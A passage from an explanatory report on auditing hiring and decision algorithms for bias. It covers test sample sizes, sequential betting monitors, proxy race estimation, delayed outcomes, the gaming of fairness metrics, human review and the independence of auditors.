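| 60 Black, 400 white | 41% | 89% | 62% |
| 200 Black, 400 white | 80% | 94% | 83% |
| 620 of each | 99% | 95% | 99% |

A clean result is weak evidence when the test is small. With 60 Black applicants, it barely changes the auditor's mind, but with 620, it is slightly more convincing than a significant result.

A detected disparity also needs interpreting. In the earlier example of wider advertising, women's selection rate fell even though the tool treated each woman the same way as before. The argument's opening claim is true if "a problem" means something worth investigating rather than proof of unfair treatment.

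### What a large test can establish

The most serious objection is that a large, well-designed test can show that any disparity is small. Equivalence tests do this with a fixed sample size. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) tried a version in which the auditor examines one case at a time and stops when the evidence is clear, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a limit of 4,000 cases.

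One model predicted who earns more than $50,000. It correctly identified high-earning men and women at rates that differed by 0.9 points. The audit accepted this model in 18 of 20 runs, after about 1,260 cases on average, and wrongly rejected it in the other two. Another model had a gap of 7.5 points. The audit rejected it in four runs and reached no conclusion in 16. The audit never accepted a model whose gap exceeded the tolerance, which is encouraging, but the method has no guaranteed error rates.

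A clean result can therefore support deployment, but only for the people and the version tested. Pitsiorlas and colleagues judged each model on a fixed pool of records, not on later applicants. An update can also make the result out of date. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) works out which kinds of update preserve equal selection rates. An auditor could then clear a range of future versions, as long as the vendor stayed within it, though this wouldn't protect against a change in who applies.

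### Harm before the alarm

A monitor can't count unfair rejections until they have happened. If the tool in the example above sets off an alarm after 220 Black applicants, about 26 of them will already have been rejected because of the gap.

Without monitoring, a biased system can affect far more people. The Dutch Executive Agency for Education used an algorithm to give students risk scores from 2012 to 2023. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Proroković, Persson and Snoek (2025) examined records of more than 250,000 students and found a disparity between those with a non-European migration background and those with a Dutch or other European one. Regular checks could have revealed it years earlier, but only a test before the algorithm was put into use could have protected the first students.

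This is a good reason to test before deployment as well, and to start by using the system for only a few decisions or by hiding its output from staff. The more serious and permanent the harm, the less an organisation should rely on catching it afterwards. An employer may be able to interview a wrongly rejected applicant the following month, but a hospital can't undo a missed cancer.

### Alarms that nobody acts on

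Monitoring can produce a monthly chart that nobody reads. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) argues that dashboards that track bias in police forces have an effect only if someone acts on them. In *The Technology of Outrage*, Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) make a similar point about fairness toolkits, which may help people test and monitor systems but do not prevent or repair the damage.

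*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a model that scored children's risk for a national alert system in Latin America. The model missed 27% of the children it should have identified. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it. They may have acted on the findings privately, but outsiders couldn't check.

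It is hard to say how often organisations ignore their monitors. Black and colleagues surveyed research on fairness at each stage of building and using a model, and found that researchers had neglected deployment and monitoring.

### When the monitored measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law also applies after deployment. A manager who must report an impact ratio every month can bring the ratio above 0.8 by adjusting the cut-off in the last week.

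Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, study "enforcers", programs that override decisions to keep a fairness measure within a chosen range. The simplest enforcer gives a favourable result whenever the average so far is at or below the target, and an unfavourable one otherwise. In hiring, that would mean passing the next woman if women's pass rate was too low and rejecting her if it was too high, regardless of her application. A monthly report on pass rates would look excellent even though these decisions ignored the applications. Cano and colleagues use this enforcer to prove that enforcement is possible, not as a recommendation.

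Constant adjustment can also create a gap between groups. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a standard correction to models from fields including lending, health and education. The correction reduced the gap in 9 of 14 cases where it was originally above 20 percentage points, but increased it in 3 of 4 cases where it was below 5. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a nearly fair model is better left alone.

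An organisation can make gaming harder by tracking several measures and having an outsider check a random sample of individual decisions. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) describes an audit designed for use against a "fairness-aware adversary". These methods don't eliminate gaming, so monitoring has no clear advantage over a deployment gate in this respect.

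### The version that survives

The original argument's distinction between the two uses is too sharp. A manager who keeps a tool running because the monitor has not flagged any bias is also relying on a clean result. Monitoring does have the advantages that its evidence comes from the people the system actually affects and accumulates over time.

Passing a bias test is not enough on its own to justify deployment, though a large test can show that the disparity was below a stated limit for the people, version and settings tested. As those change, the organisation needs new evidence from the system in use, and someone must be able to act on it. Testing before deployment is still necessary because it can prevent harm that monitoring would only record. Galdón-Clavell reached a similar conclusion about monitoring from the Barcelona audit, where the gap between men and women changed so much over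 five years that a periodic assessment alone could not establish fairness.

### What to record

For each decision, the organisation should log the date, the software version, the cut-off, the tool's score or recommendation, the person's final decision and, later, the outcome. Without the version and the cut-off, nobody can tell whether an alarm followed an update or a change in applicants. The organisation should keep group membership in a separate file that the people making decisions can't see.

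Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, present a free tool that reads such a log. The user writes a rule, such as "warn me if the selection rates of two groups differ by more than this amount", and the software checks it as new records arrive. They tried it on a public EU database in which large online platforms must explain their moderation decisions. In December 2025 the Google Play Store moderated more than 90% of reported Italian and English content automatically, but the share for German often fell below 80% and rose to nearly 100% at weekends. The test shows that outsiders can monitor a company without its help if the law makes it publish records, though it doesn't show that German speakers got worse decisions.

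### Working out who belongs to which group

The most reliable way to learn applicants' race or sex is to ask them, but many don't answer, and US lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages. Analysts often estimate race from surname and address instead. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines the two:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / total

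The total is the sum of the same product over every race, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and an area is home to 0.02% of the country's Black people and 0.01% of its white people. For someone with that surname who lives there, the probability of being Black is:

0.4 × 0.02 / (0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.01) ≈ 57%

The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false when relatives live near each other.

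Even a fairly accurate estimate can hide a disparity. Suppose 800 white and 200 Black people apply, and the tool selects 50% of the white applicants and 35% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. The estimate mislabels 10% of the white applicants and 20% of the Black applicants:

| | Labelled white | Labelled Black |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 720 | 80 |
| Black applicants | 40 | 160 |
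| Selected | 374 (49%) | 96 (40%) |

Although the labels are right for 88% of people, each labelled group includes some people from the other, which makes the two groups look more alike. The measured ratio is 0.81, so the monitor raises no alert.

Errors in estimating people's race can make a disparity look either too small or too large. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, compared estimated race with the race that North Carolina voters had reported themselves, and linked both to local car insurance premiums. The errors distorted the estimated disparities because they depended on a neighbourhood's racial mix and wealth, which are also related to premiums.

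Reporting a range is safer. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) describes ways to calculate an upper limit on the true disparity from the error rate of the estimate. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) covers cases where the company's records contain no demographic data but a separate source does, and finds every possible combination of the two. Proroković and colleagues' tool looks for disparities without data on demographic groups, but they describe its findings as a starting point for human experts.

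### Waiting for outcomes

A monitor can compare selection rates on the day of the decision, but it can't compare error rates until someone knows whether the decision was right. When Baumeister and colleagues ran FairMon on records of scores predicting reoffending, they had to allow two years to see whether each person reoffended.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the "blind period". In the meantime, an organisation can watch for warning signs, such as a shift in applicants' characteristics or in the scores. Solozobov tested this approach by introducing artificial changes into data on about 590,000 payment transactions, some of them fraudulent. The checks detected every change in the transactions themselves but missed every case where the transactions looked the same and the signs of fraud had changed. Although the study is about fraud,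 a monitor of a hiring tool would miss the same kind of change. If a job becomes remote, living nearby may stop predicting who stays, even though the applications look the same as before.

Early outcomes can also mislead. Suppose a lender counts a two-year loan as repaid only at the end of its term, but some borrowers default after six months. One year into these loans, every known outcome is a default. A group whose loans are newer will therefore look riskier, even if it eventually repays as often as other groups. The lender can avoid this by comparing loans at the same age, for instance by the share in default after 12 months.

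An employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done, but it can estimate this by advancing a small random sample of them, as Bana suggested. Suppose a tool rejects 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The employer interviews 50 of each at random and finds that 10 of the men and 20 of the women are suited to the job. The employer could then estimate that the tool turned away about 200 suitable men and 400 suitable women, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. This would be more expensive for a lender, since some of the people in the sample would default.

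### Why repeated tests mislead

An employer that runs an ordinary significance test every month will eventually get a false alarm. At the 5% level, a fair tool passes each test 95% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the employer instead adds each month's applicants to the earlier ones and tests the total, the results overlap and the chance is about 25%. That is still five times the stated rate, and it rises with more tests.

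The employer could make each test stricter, for example by running the first at 2.5%, the next at 1.25%, and halving the level each time, so that the levels never add up to more than 5%. By the tenth test, though, the level would be about 0.005%, and the monitor would miss all but very large gaps.

### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a test that an organisation can check as often as it likes. Imagine a sceptic who thinks the tool favours white applicants and starts with £1. Applicants arrive in pairs, one white and one Black, and before each pair the sceptic bets a fraction λ of her money that the white applicant will do better. Her wealth after pair t is:

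wealthₜ = wealthₜ₋₁ × [1 + λₜ(Wₜ − Bₜ)]

W is 1 if the tool selects the white applicant and 0 if not, and B is defined the same way for the Black applicant. If the tool selects both or neither, her wealth doesn't change.

The alarm sounds when the sceptic's wealth reaches £1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. If α is 5%, the alarm sounds at £20. If the tool selects both groups equally often, she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, however long she plays and however often anyone checks. This is because her bets are then fair, so her average wealth stays at £1 whatever her strategy. She can't go into debt, so if more than one sceptic in 20 reached £20 and stopped, the average would be above £1.

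Suppose the tool selects 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants, and the sceptic always bets a fifth of her money. Her wealth rises by 20% when the tool selects only the white applicant, which happens in 31% of pairs, and falls by 20% when it selects only the Black applicant, which happens in 19%. With average luck:

| Pairs so far | Only white applicant selected | Only Black applicant selected | Wealth |
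|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31 | 19 | £4.10 |
| 200 | 62 | 38 | £16.90 |
| 220 | 68 | 42 | £20.60 |

The alarm sounds after about 220 pairs. Luck matters a lot, and 100 pairs or 400 would not be unusual.

A fifth happens to be close to the best bet for this gap, but nobody would know that in advance. Chugg and colleagues' bettor starts by staking nothing and adjusts her stake after every pair, up to half her wealth. She can also bet in favour of Black applicants, so the test detects a gap in either direction. Her strategy usually takes longer to detect a gap than betting a well-chosen amount from the start. A gap half as large also takes at least four times as long to detect.

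Few organisations would want an alarm for a difference of half a percentage point. To allow a tolerance, the bettor subtracts it from her winnings and splits her money between two games, one for each direction. She stops when either game reaches 2/α (here 40) times its starting stake. With a tolerance of 5 points, the 12-point gap in the example takes about 740 pairs to detect, even with a well-chosen bet. By then about 89 Black applicants have missed out, compared with 26 when there was no tolerance. An organisation that wants early warning should therefore use a small tolerance to trigger an investigation and a larger one to stop the system.

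Real applicants don't arrive in pairs. If ten white applicants come for every Black applicant, the bettor can wait for the next Black applicant and compare that person's result with the average for the white applicants. With four groups, she can play three games, each comparing two groups, and raise the alarm at £60 instead of £20.

Chugg and colleagues compared the betting method with ordinary tests on data about credit, income and health insurance. Repeated tests without a correction were sometimes faster, but only when their false-alarm rate was above about 50%. With a correction like the halving rule, they were usually slower than the betting method. The researchers knew everyone's group and outcome in these experiments, which people monitoring a real system often don't.

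Late outcomes can undermine the guarantee. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which is about a different kind of system, proves that a similar betting guarantee still holds if the delays are unrelated to the outcomes. Loans don't meet this condition, because defaults appear before repayments. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) warns that most methods of this kind fail when delays differ between the groups in an experiment. It avoids the problem by measuring results by calendar date.

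### Monitors that report a range

The betting test signals only when there is enough evidence of a gap. If it gives no signal, the tool could be fair, or too few people could have applied to tell. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, built monitors that report a range for the size of the gap after every decision. In their examples, which include bank lending, each update took less than a millisecond.

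They offer two kinds of range. A "pointwise" range has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true value at any one moment, while a "uniform" range has a 95% chance of containing it at every moment from start to finish. The uniform range is wider, but an organisation that monitors continuously needs it. Cano and colleagues point out that a pointwise monitor that runs forever will almost certainly be wrong at some point. With a uniform range, the organisation can raise an alarm when the whole range is beyond the limit, and report that the gap has been acceptable when the whole range is within it.

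That reassurance depends on what the designer assumes about change. Henzinger and colleagues assume that the system's underlying probabilities stay the same, so their ranges can be wrong if its fairness drifts. Cano and colleagues prove that without any such assumption, no monitor can predict how a system will behave over an unlimited future. Their example is a coin that always lands tails until some unknown toss and always lands heads afterwards. Nobody can tell from a long run of tails whether the change will ever come.

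### Detecting a change

A monitor can also be slow to detect drift in a system that has been fair for a long time. If the sceptic bets a fifth of her money on each of 1,000 pairs while the tool is fair, she will typically lose almost everything and then need more than 900 further pairs to detect a 12-point gap. Chugg and colleagues' bettor avoids most of this loss by betting very little while no gap is visible. An organisation can also restart the test after each software update, but each restart brings another chance of a false alarm, of up to 5%.

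Some monitoring methods will eventually raise a false alarm but are designed to limit how soon that happens on average. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monthly check of whether a lender's model still distinguishes risky borrowers from safe ones. If nothing changes, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months. The check measures accuracy rather than fairness, but a lender could plan its staffing around that kind of guarantee.

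Narla uses an older method from factory quality control, the cumulative sum. It ignores gaps of up to 11 percentage points, adds up anything beyond that, and raises an alert when the total passes 10. A gap of 14 points adds 3 at each check, so the alert comes at the fourth, while a gap of 10.5 never triggers it. This catches a moderate gap that persists, which a separate test each month might miss. Narla tried it only on simulated changes and gives no limit on false alarms. Companies can also buy monitoring software such as Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, which measures bias on a schedule and sends an alert when the confidence interval falls outside an allowed range.

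### From measurement to control

Henzinger and colleagues call their monitors passive because they can only warn. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses much larger dangers, points out that detecting a hazard may change nothing if nobody has the authority to intervene. The same applies to detecting bias. The EU's AI Act will require employers to monitor high-risk hiring tools, but employers will still have to decide what happens after an alarm.

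The organisation should choose its limits before it sees any results. Otherwise, a manager who sees a ratio of 0.78 could lower the limit to 0.75. A sensible plan has two limits. For example, the organisation might investigate when the best estimate of the impact ratio falls below 0.85, and stop using the tool when the whole uniform range is below 0.8. The plan also needs a rule for small groups, whose range may never be narrow enough to trigger a stop. If the range still includes 0.6 after six months, someone should examine individual decisions by hand.

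A named person, preferably one whose bonus doesn't depend on the tool, must have the power to stop it. In Amsterdam, the official responsible for Smart Check ended the pilot without waiting for proof of bias. Whoever has this power also needs a fallback, such as staff who can screen applications, because stopping the tool is much harder if applications then pile up. The fallback needs monitoring too, since people can also be biased.

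A deadline prevents the employer from using a tool indefinitely while investigating an alarm. The employer could allow ten working days to explain the alarm, then stop using the tool unless the named person gives written reasons for keeping it. That way, a busy manager can't keep the tool running by doing nothing. False alarms will sometimes interrupt the use of fair tools. A company that runs the betting test on 100 perfectly fair tools should expect up to five false alarms, so the plan should limit the disruption caused by a short pause.

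Before the tool returns to use, someone has to check that the repair worked. A smaller gap the following month may only mean that different people applied. A better approach, which Ceross and Zhu (2026) tested in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, is to run the old and new versions on the same people.

Even with this approach, confidence intervals can be unreliable. In Ceross and Zhu's simulations, 95% intervals calculated one common way contained the true change about 92% of the time, and those calculated another way only about 85%. They recommend deciding in advance how large an improvement has to be and reporting each group's results separately, which would also reveal levelling down.

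Fixing the tool doesn't help the people it has already rejected unfairly. The employer has to identify them, and a group's impact ratio doesn't show who they are. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, scores each person twice, the second time with race, sex and closely related details changed to those of the favoured group. If a rejected applicant would then have passed, a reviewer looks at the case. On a standard set of income records, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group.

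That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because Barach defines harm as a decision that changes in this same test. The method also misses any related detail that nobody listed, and correcting the decisions it flagged did not raise the impact ratio to 0.8. It is still a practical way to decide whose application to reread first.

If the employer acts while the job is still open, it can interview the people it wrongly rejected. Otherwise, it can tell them what happened, consider them for the next vacancy and, where the law provides for it, pay compensation. The employer can do this only if it has kept their applications and contact details, so it has to plan for redress before the first alarm.

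## What a decision to deploy should rest on

An employer can test a hiring tool for bias, monitor it and compensate the people it wrongly rejects, and still have no good reason to use it. Bias auditors compare the tool's results across groups, but they seldom check whether it does its job, whether software should make the decision, or what a rejected applicant can do about a mistake. Whoever approves the tool needs to answer those questions too, and can't answer all of them with statistics.

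### Whether the tool works

A tool that picks applicants at random treats every group alike. With enough applicants, its impact ratio will be close to 1.0 and its error rates will be nearly equal across groups. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants are suited to a job and the employer can interview 200. The random tool will find about 60 suitable people. If a manager skimming the CVs would have found 90, using the tool makes the employer's hiring worse, even though the tool is fair.

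*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that audits of hiring tools concentrate on the four-fifths rule and rarely mention whether anyone has validated the tool's predictions. The paper examines 283 reported failures of automated systems from 2012 to 2021. Some developers tried to do the impossible, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others made engineering mistakes, failed to foresee how people would use the system, or exaggerated what it could do. New York's transport authority went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. A collection of failures can't show how often systems fail, and the technology has improved greatly since 2021. But even an excellent model can't predict who will do a job well if the application doesn't contain the relevant information.

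A tool can also predict accurately but serve its purpose badly. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised Black patients' share of those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who only compared predicted costs with actual costs could have missed the problem.

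An employer makes the same mistake if it trains a tool on ratings from managers who underrate women. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions that would make developers record why the prediction is a legitimate task and why their data suit it.

### Whether software should make the decision

Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in the reoffending scores, courts that relied on them would still have been detaining people for crimes they might commit. People disagree about whether that is ever acceptable, and equal error rates can't resolve that disagreement.

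Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, want organisations to have that argument before they use such systems. "Predictive optimization" is their term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They describe seven flaws, several of them familiar from earlier sections, including poor stand-ins for the real goal, training data that don't resemble the people affected, differences between groups, and gaming.

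One of the other flaws is that people can predict an outcome accurately and still not know what to do about it. A defendant who is likely to miss a court date may need a reminder, which reduces missed appearances, rather than jail. Another is that some outcomes are hard to predict by any method. A formula that used two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as Northpointe's software, which had access to 137.

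Wang and colleagues conclude that these systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers and users should have to show otherwise. At present, it is usually critics who have to demonstrate harm, one system at a time. Wang and colleagues offer 27 questions for a developer to answer.

Their evidence is a table of eight systems, including HireVue's, and seven flaws. They found some evidence for all 56 combinations of system and flaw, but in 34 of them it was partial or circumstantial, sometimes taken from a similar system. They blame this partly on company secrecy, which is plausible. They chose the eight systems because their consequences are serious, so the table isn't a fair sample of predictive software. The table is a good reason to ask the 27 questions, but weaker support for presuming that every such system will fail them.

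Jon Kleinberg and colleagues also make a respectable case that prediction alone is enough for some decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella. Their medical example is hip and knee replacement, which does little good for a patient who dies within a year. They calculated that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% of patients to healthier ones would avoid 10,512 futile operations, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would live past a year.

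Wang and colleagues object that nearly 80% of the postponements would be mistakes. That is a serious harm to the people who wait in pain, but the figure leaves out the healthier patients who would get the operations instead. A fair comparison would measure how much each group benefits from surgery. Predicting death doesn't measure that, so the critics are right on this point that the umbrella comparison is misleading.

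An organisation owes more justification when the stakes are higher. Wang and colleagues would require more from a court than from a travel agency choosing whom to send a holiday offer. They would also require more where people have no alternative. A job applicant can usually try another employer, though that helps less when many employers use the same vendor, as 156 did with pymetrics.

Wang and colleagues also suggest simpler substitutes. An employer could set minimum qualifications and draw lots among the people who meet them. This is cheap and hard to game, and an employer who does it admits that nobody can rank the remaining candidates reliably. A lottery would be a poor choice where good predictions are available, and they say it may not suit decisions such as bail.

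### Whether people can contest the outcome

In Michigan, software called MIDAS wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. Raji, Kumar and colleagues describe one claimant, Brian Russell, who had to file for bankruptcy and waited two years for the state to clear him. Even if the software had accused every racial group at the same rate, he would have suffered the same harm.

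To challenge a decision, a person needs to see the data behind it, understand the reason for it, and reach someone with the power to change it. Wang and colleagues found that none of the eight systems they examined seemed to offer this adequately. They argue that a proper appeals process would undermine automation's main selling point, which is saving labour.

The time an employer saves by using software to reject applicants depends on how many of them appeal. Suppose software rejects 10,000 applicants whose CVs would have taken staff three minutes each to read, or 500 hours in total. If 5% of them appeal and each appeal takes half an hour, the employer spends 250 hours on appeals, which halves the saving. Appeals also miss mistakes that go unreported, and people with little time or confidence may be the least likely to complain. The employer should therefore recheck a random sample of the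 rejected applicants who didn't appeal.

### Whether human review catches mistakes

Many organisations rely on a person to check the software's recommendations. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) says that this is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are bad at the oversight expected of them. The policies can therefore create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm an algorithm does.

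In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested human review in a hiring experiment with 528 people. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. The researchers matched the candidates' qualifications and indicated race through names and membership of student and cultural groups. Some participants saw recommendations that favoured white candidates, and others saw ones that favoured Black, Hispanic or Asian candidates.

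Without software recommendations, or with balanced ones, people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. With biased recommendations, they favoured the same group as the software up to 90% of the time, whichever group that was. Under some conditions, even people who thought the recommendations were poor followed them. People who first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status chose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype 13% more often, so training may help a little.

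The experiment was a hard test for reviewers. The candidates were about equally good, so a participant who followed the software did not end up with a worse candidate for any one vacancy. Each participant also saw only four vacancies, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. A recruiter might resist if the software rejected an obviously better candidate, but a biased tool can have the most influence on decisions about borderline candidates.

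An employer can test its reviewers by slipping known mistakes into their work and correcting any they miss before anyone loses an interview. If reviewers catch 30 of 100, the employer shouldn't say that human review solves the tool's errors. Green proposes something similar for governments. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public would then have to review and approve the plan. This would slow down useful systems as well as bad ones, and voters could still approve a bad system. It would also be hard to apply to private employers, which don't answer to voters.

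### The "power test"

Ragnedda and Ruiu would have auditors apply a "power test" alongside the fairness score. It covers who defined the problem, what would happen without automation, who controls the software and data, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. They would add the test to existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews instead of creating a new regulator, and limit it to important decisions such as those about jobs, health or welfare. Companies could put genuine trade secrets in a confidential annex.

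They expect critics to say that auditors shouldn't decide public policy. They agree, but reply that whoever told the software what to predict has already made a policy choice, and that the auditor only makes it visible.

Their healthcare example supports their case less than it seems to. Researchers exposed the problem by comparing how sick Black and white patients were at the same score, which is a form of bias detection. A hospital could have written "we use cost to represent need" on a form and thought it reasonable. With the power test, an auditor would have known where to look, but someone would still have had to compare the patients. Without a rule about which answers are unacceptable, the test could also become another document that people cite as proof of good conduct.

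### The case for going ahead anyway

All these demands make it easier to refuse a tool, and refusal can harm people too. Human decisions are often biased, inconsistent and hard to inspect. Suppose 500 women and 500 men are suited to a job:

| | Suited women rejected | Suited men rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Managers reading CVs | 200 | 150 |
| Software | 140 | 100 |

The software still rejects more women than men. But an employer that refuses to use it for that reason will wrongly reject another 60 women and 50 men. The software should be compared with what the organisation does now, though few organisations besides Amsterdam have measured that.

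A biased tool can affect hiring at every employer that buys it, not just the few vacancies that a biased manager affects. This is true even if software is easier to correct than people are, as its defenders also argue.

Whether an imperfect audit is better than none depends on what buyers would do without it. Imagine a market of 100 tools, of which 30 are biased, and an audit that catches 12 of the 30 and never fails a fair tool. Buyers use every tool that passes. If they would otherwise use all 100, the audit reduces the number of biased tools in use from 30 to 18. If they would otherwise be wary and use only half, the audit raises that number from about 15 to 18. It would also bring 35 more fair tools into use, so buyers might still be better off, but the applicants whom the three extra biased tools reject would not be.

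### Audits that expose faults

The best-known evidence that audits improve systems comes from researchers who weren't trying to approve a system. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies the results about seven weeks before the findings became public.

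Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and added two companies that the original study hadn't named. The table gives the difference in error rates between the groups with the most and fewest errors, in percentage points:

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |
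| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the original audit and reduced the gap. IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they announced their updates. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, but their gaps in 2018 were still large. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon, which by then had also been publicly audited, had one of the smallest gaps on this task.

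The improvement was narrow. *Saving Face* found large disparities in the same companies' software on tasks that nobody had publicly audited. It also questions whether software should guess people's gender at all, since even a correct guess can do harm. A company can also choose a flattering way to measure its progress. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women by including only results with a confidence score of at least 99%. Raji and Buolamwini counted every result and found 17%.

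Bias detection is best at finding faults, and these researchers used it for that. They found a large one and named several competitors at once, which gave each company a reason to fix the fault before the others did. Their results don't show that a company's own audit, which it may never publish, would have the same effect. A good score on a critic's test also doesn't make a product acceptable. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that the facial recognition company Clearview AI used a civil liberties group's method to claim it was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" while it faced legal action over how it had collected its images of faces.

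### What accountants mean by assurance

Accountants use different terms for different amounts of evidence. When they audit a company's accounts, they give "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no serious errors. In a cheaper review, they mostly question managers and look for odd figures. They then give "limited assurance", stating that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the accounts are wrong.

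Bias auditors could make the same distinction. After a small test, they should say only that they found no gap, and they should make positive statements only after tests large enough to show that the ratio is above 0.8.

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, borrow more of the accountants' method. In their "criterion audit", an independent, trained auditor checks a system against published requirements and discloses at least part of the result. Each requirement must be specific enough for the auditor to say clearly whether the system meets it. The auditor can test the system directly or check the evidence from the company's own tests. Lam and colleagues prefer the second because it is efficient and because auditors may be too generous about tests they ran themselves, though they acknowledge that direct testing protects better against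 rubber-stamping. All six authors worked with BABL AI, a company that performs such audits.

This would make audits more consistent, but the comparison with accounting is limited. Accountants have detailed standards for what a correct set of accounts looks like, but there is no agreed standard for how large a gap between groups is tolerable. Accounts also describe the past year, while an employer wants to know how a tool will treat next year's applicants.

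### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Every year, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors to half of them at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. Auditors working under these rules reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

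The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which one mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than bias. But an inspector could recalculate the results of a random sample of bias audits from the original records. An inspector doing this would quickly have noticed the New York audit that used randomly generated scores.

Raji, Xu and colleagues collected similar evidence from other industries. Motorists who can choose where to have their car's emissions tested tend to abandon stations that fail them. In a study of nearly 17,000 inspections, inspectors were more lenient at factories they had visited before. Auditors who hope to sell a client other services tend to produce more favourable reports. The evidence for making clients change auditors regularly is mixed, because a new auditor brings a fresh perspective but has to learn how the business works.

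One recommendation is a public board to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for company auditors after Enron collapsed. The board could set standards, discipline auditors and ban them from selling consulting to the companies they audit. A regulator or accreditation body could choose the auditor, and a central fund could pay. Vendors or taxpayers would bear the costs, and large companies would have an incentive to lobby the board for easy standards. A board that sets detailed standards too early could also keep a poor measure in use for years.

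Outside auditors need protection as well, since they have found many of the worst faults. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to researchers at New York University who were studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Raji, Xu and colleagues criticise laws that give access only to academics, because journalists and campaign groups also investigate. Wider access would put applicants' personal data at greater risk, though a company can reduce the risk by running the outsiders' tests on its own computers, as the city of Amsterdam did. Raji, Xu and colleagues also suggest a national system for reporting harm, so that auditors know where to look. Poorer communities often complain less, so an auditor who relied only on complaints would miss some of the people most affected.

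### Five rules and their costs

An auditor should state on the first page what the audit did not test, and a company that advertises the result should have to publish that statement beside it. Under this rule, HireVue could not have dropped ORCAA's warning from its press release, and no vendor could present an audit of one assessment as an audit of its whole product. The rule would cost almost nothing, but lawyers could hide the important limits among 50 trivial ones. A short standard form would help. It would cover the groups, jobs, software version, settings and source of data, and whether anyone had checked that high scorers do the job well.

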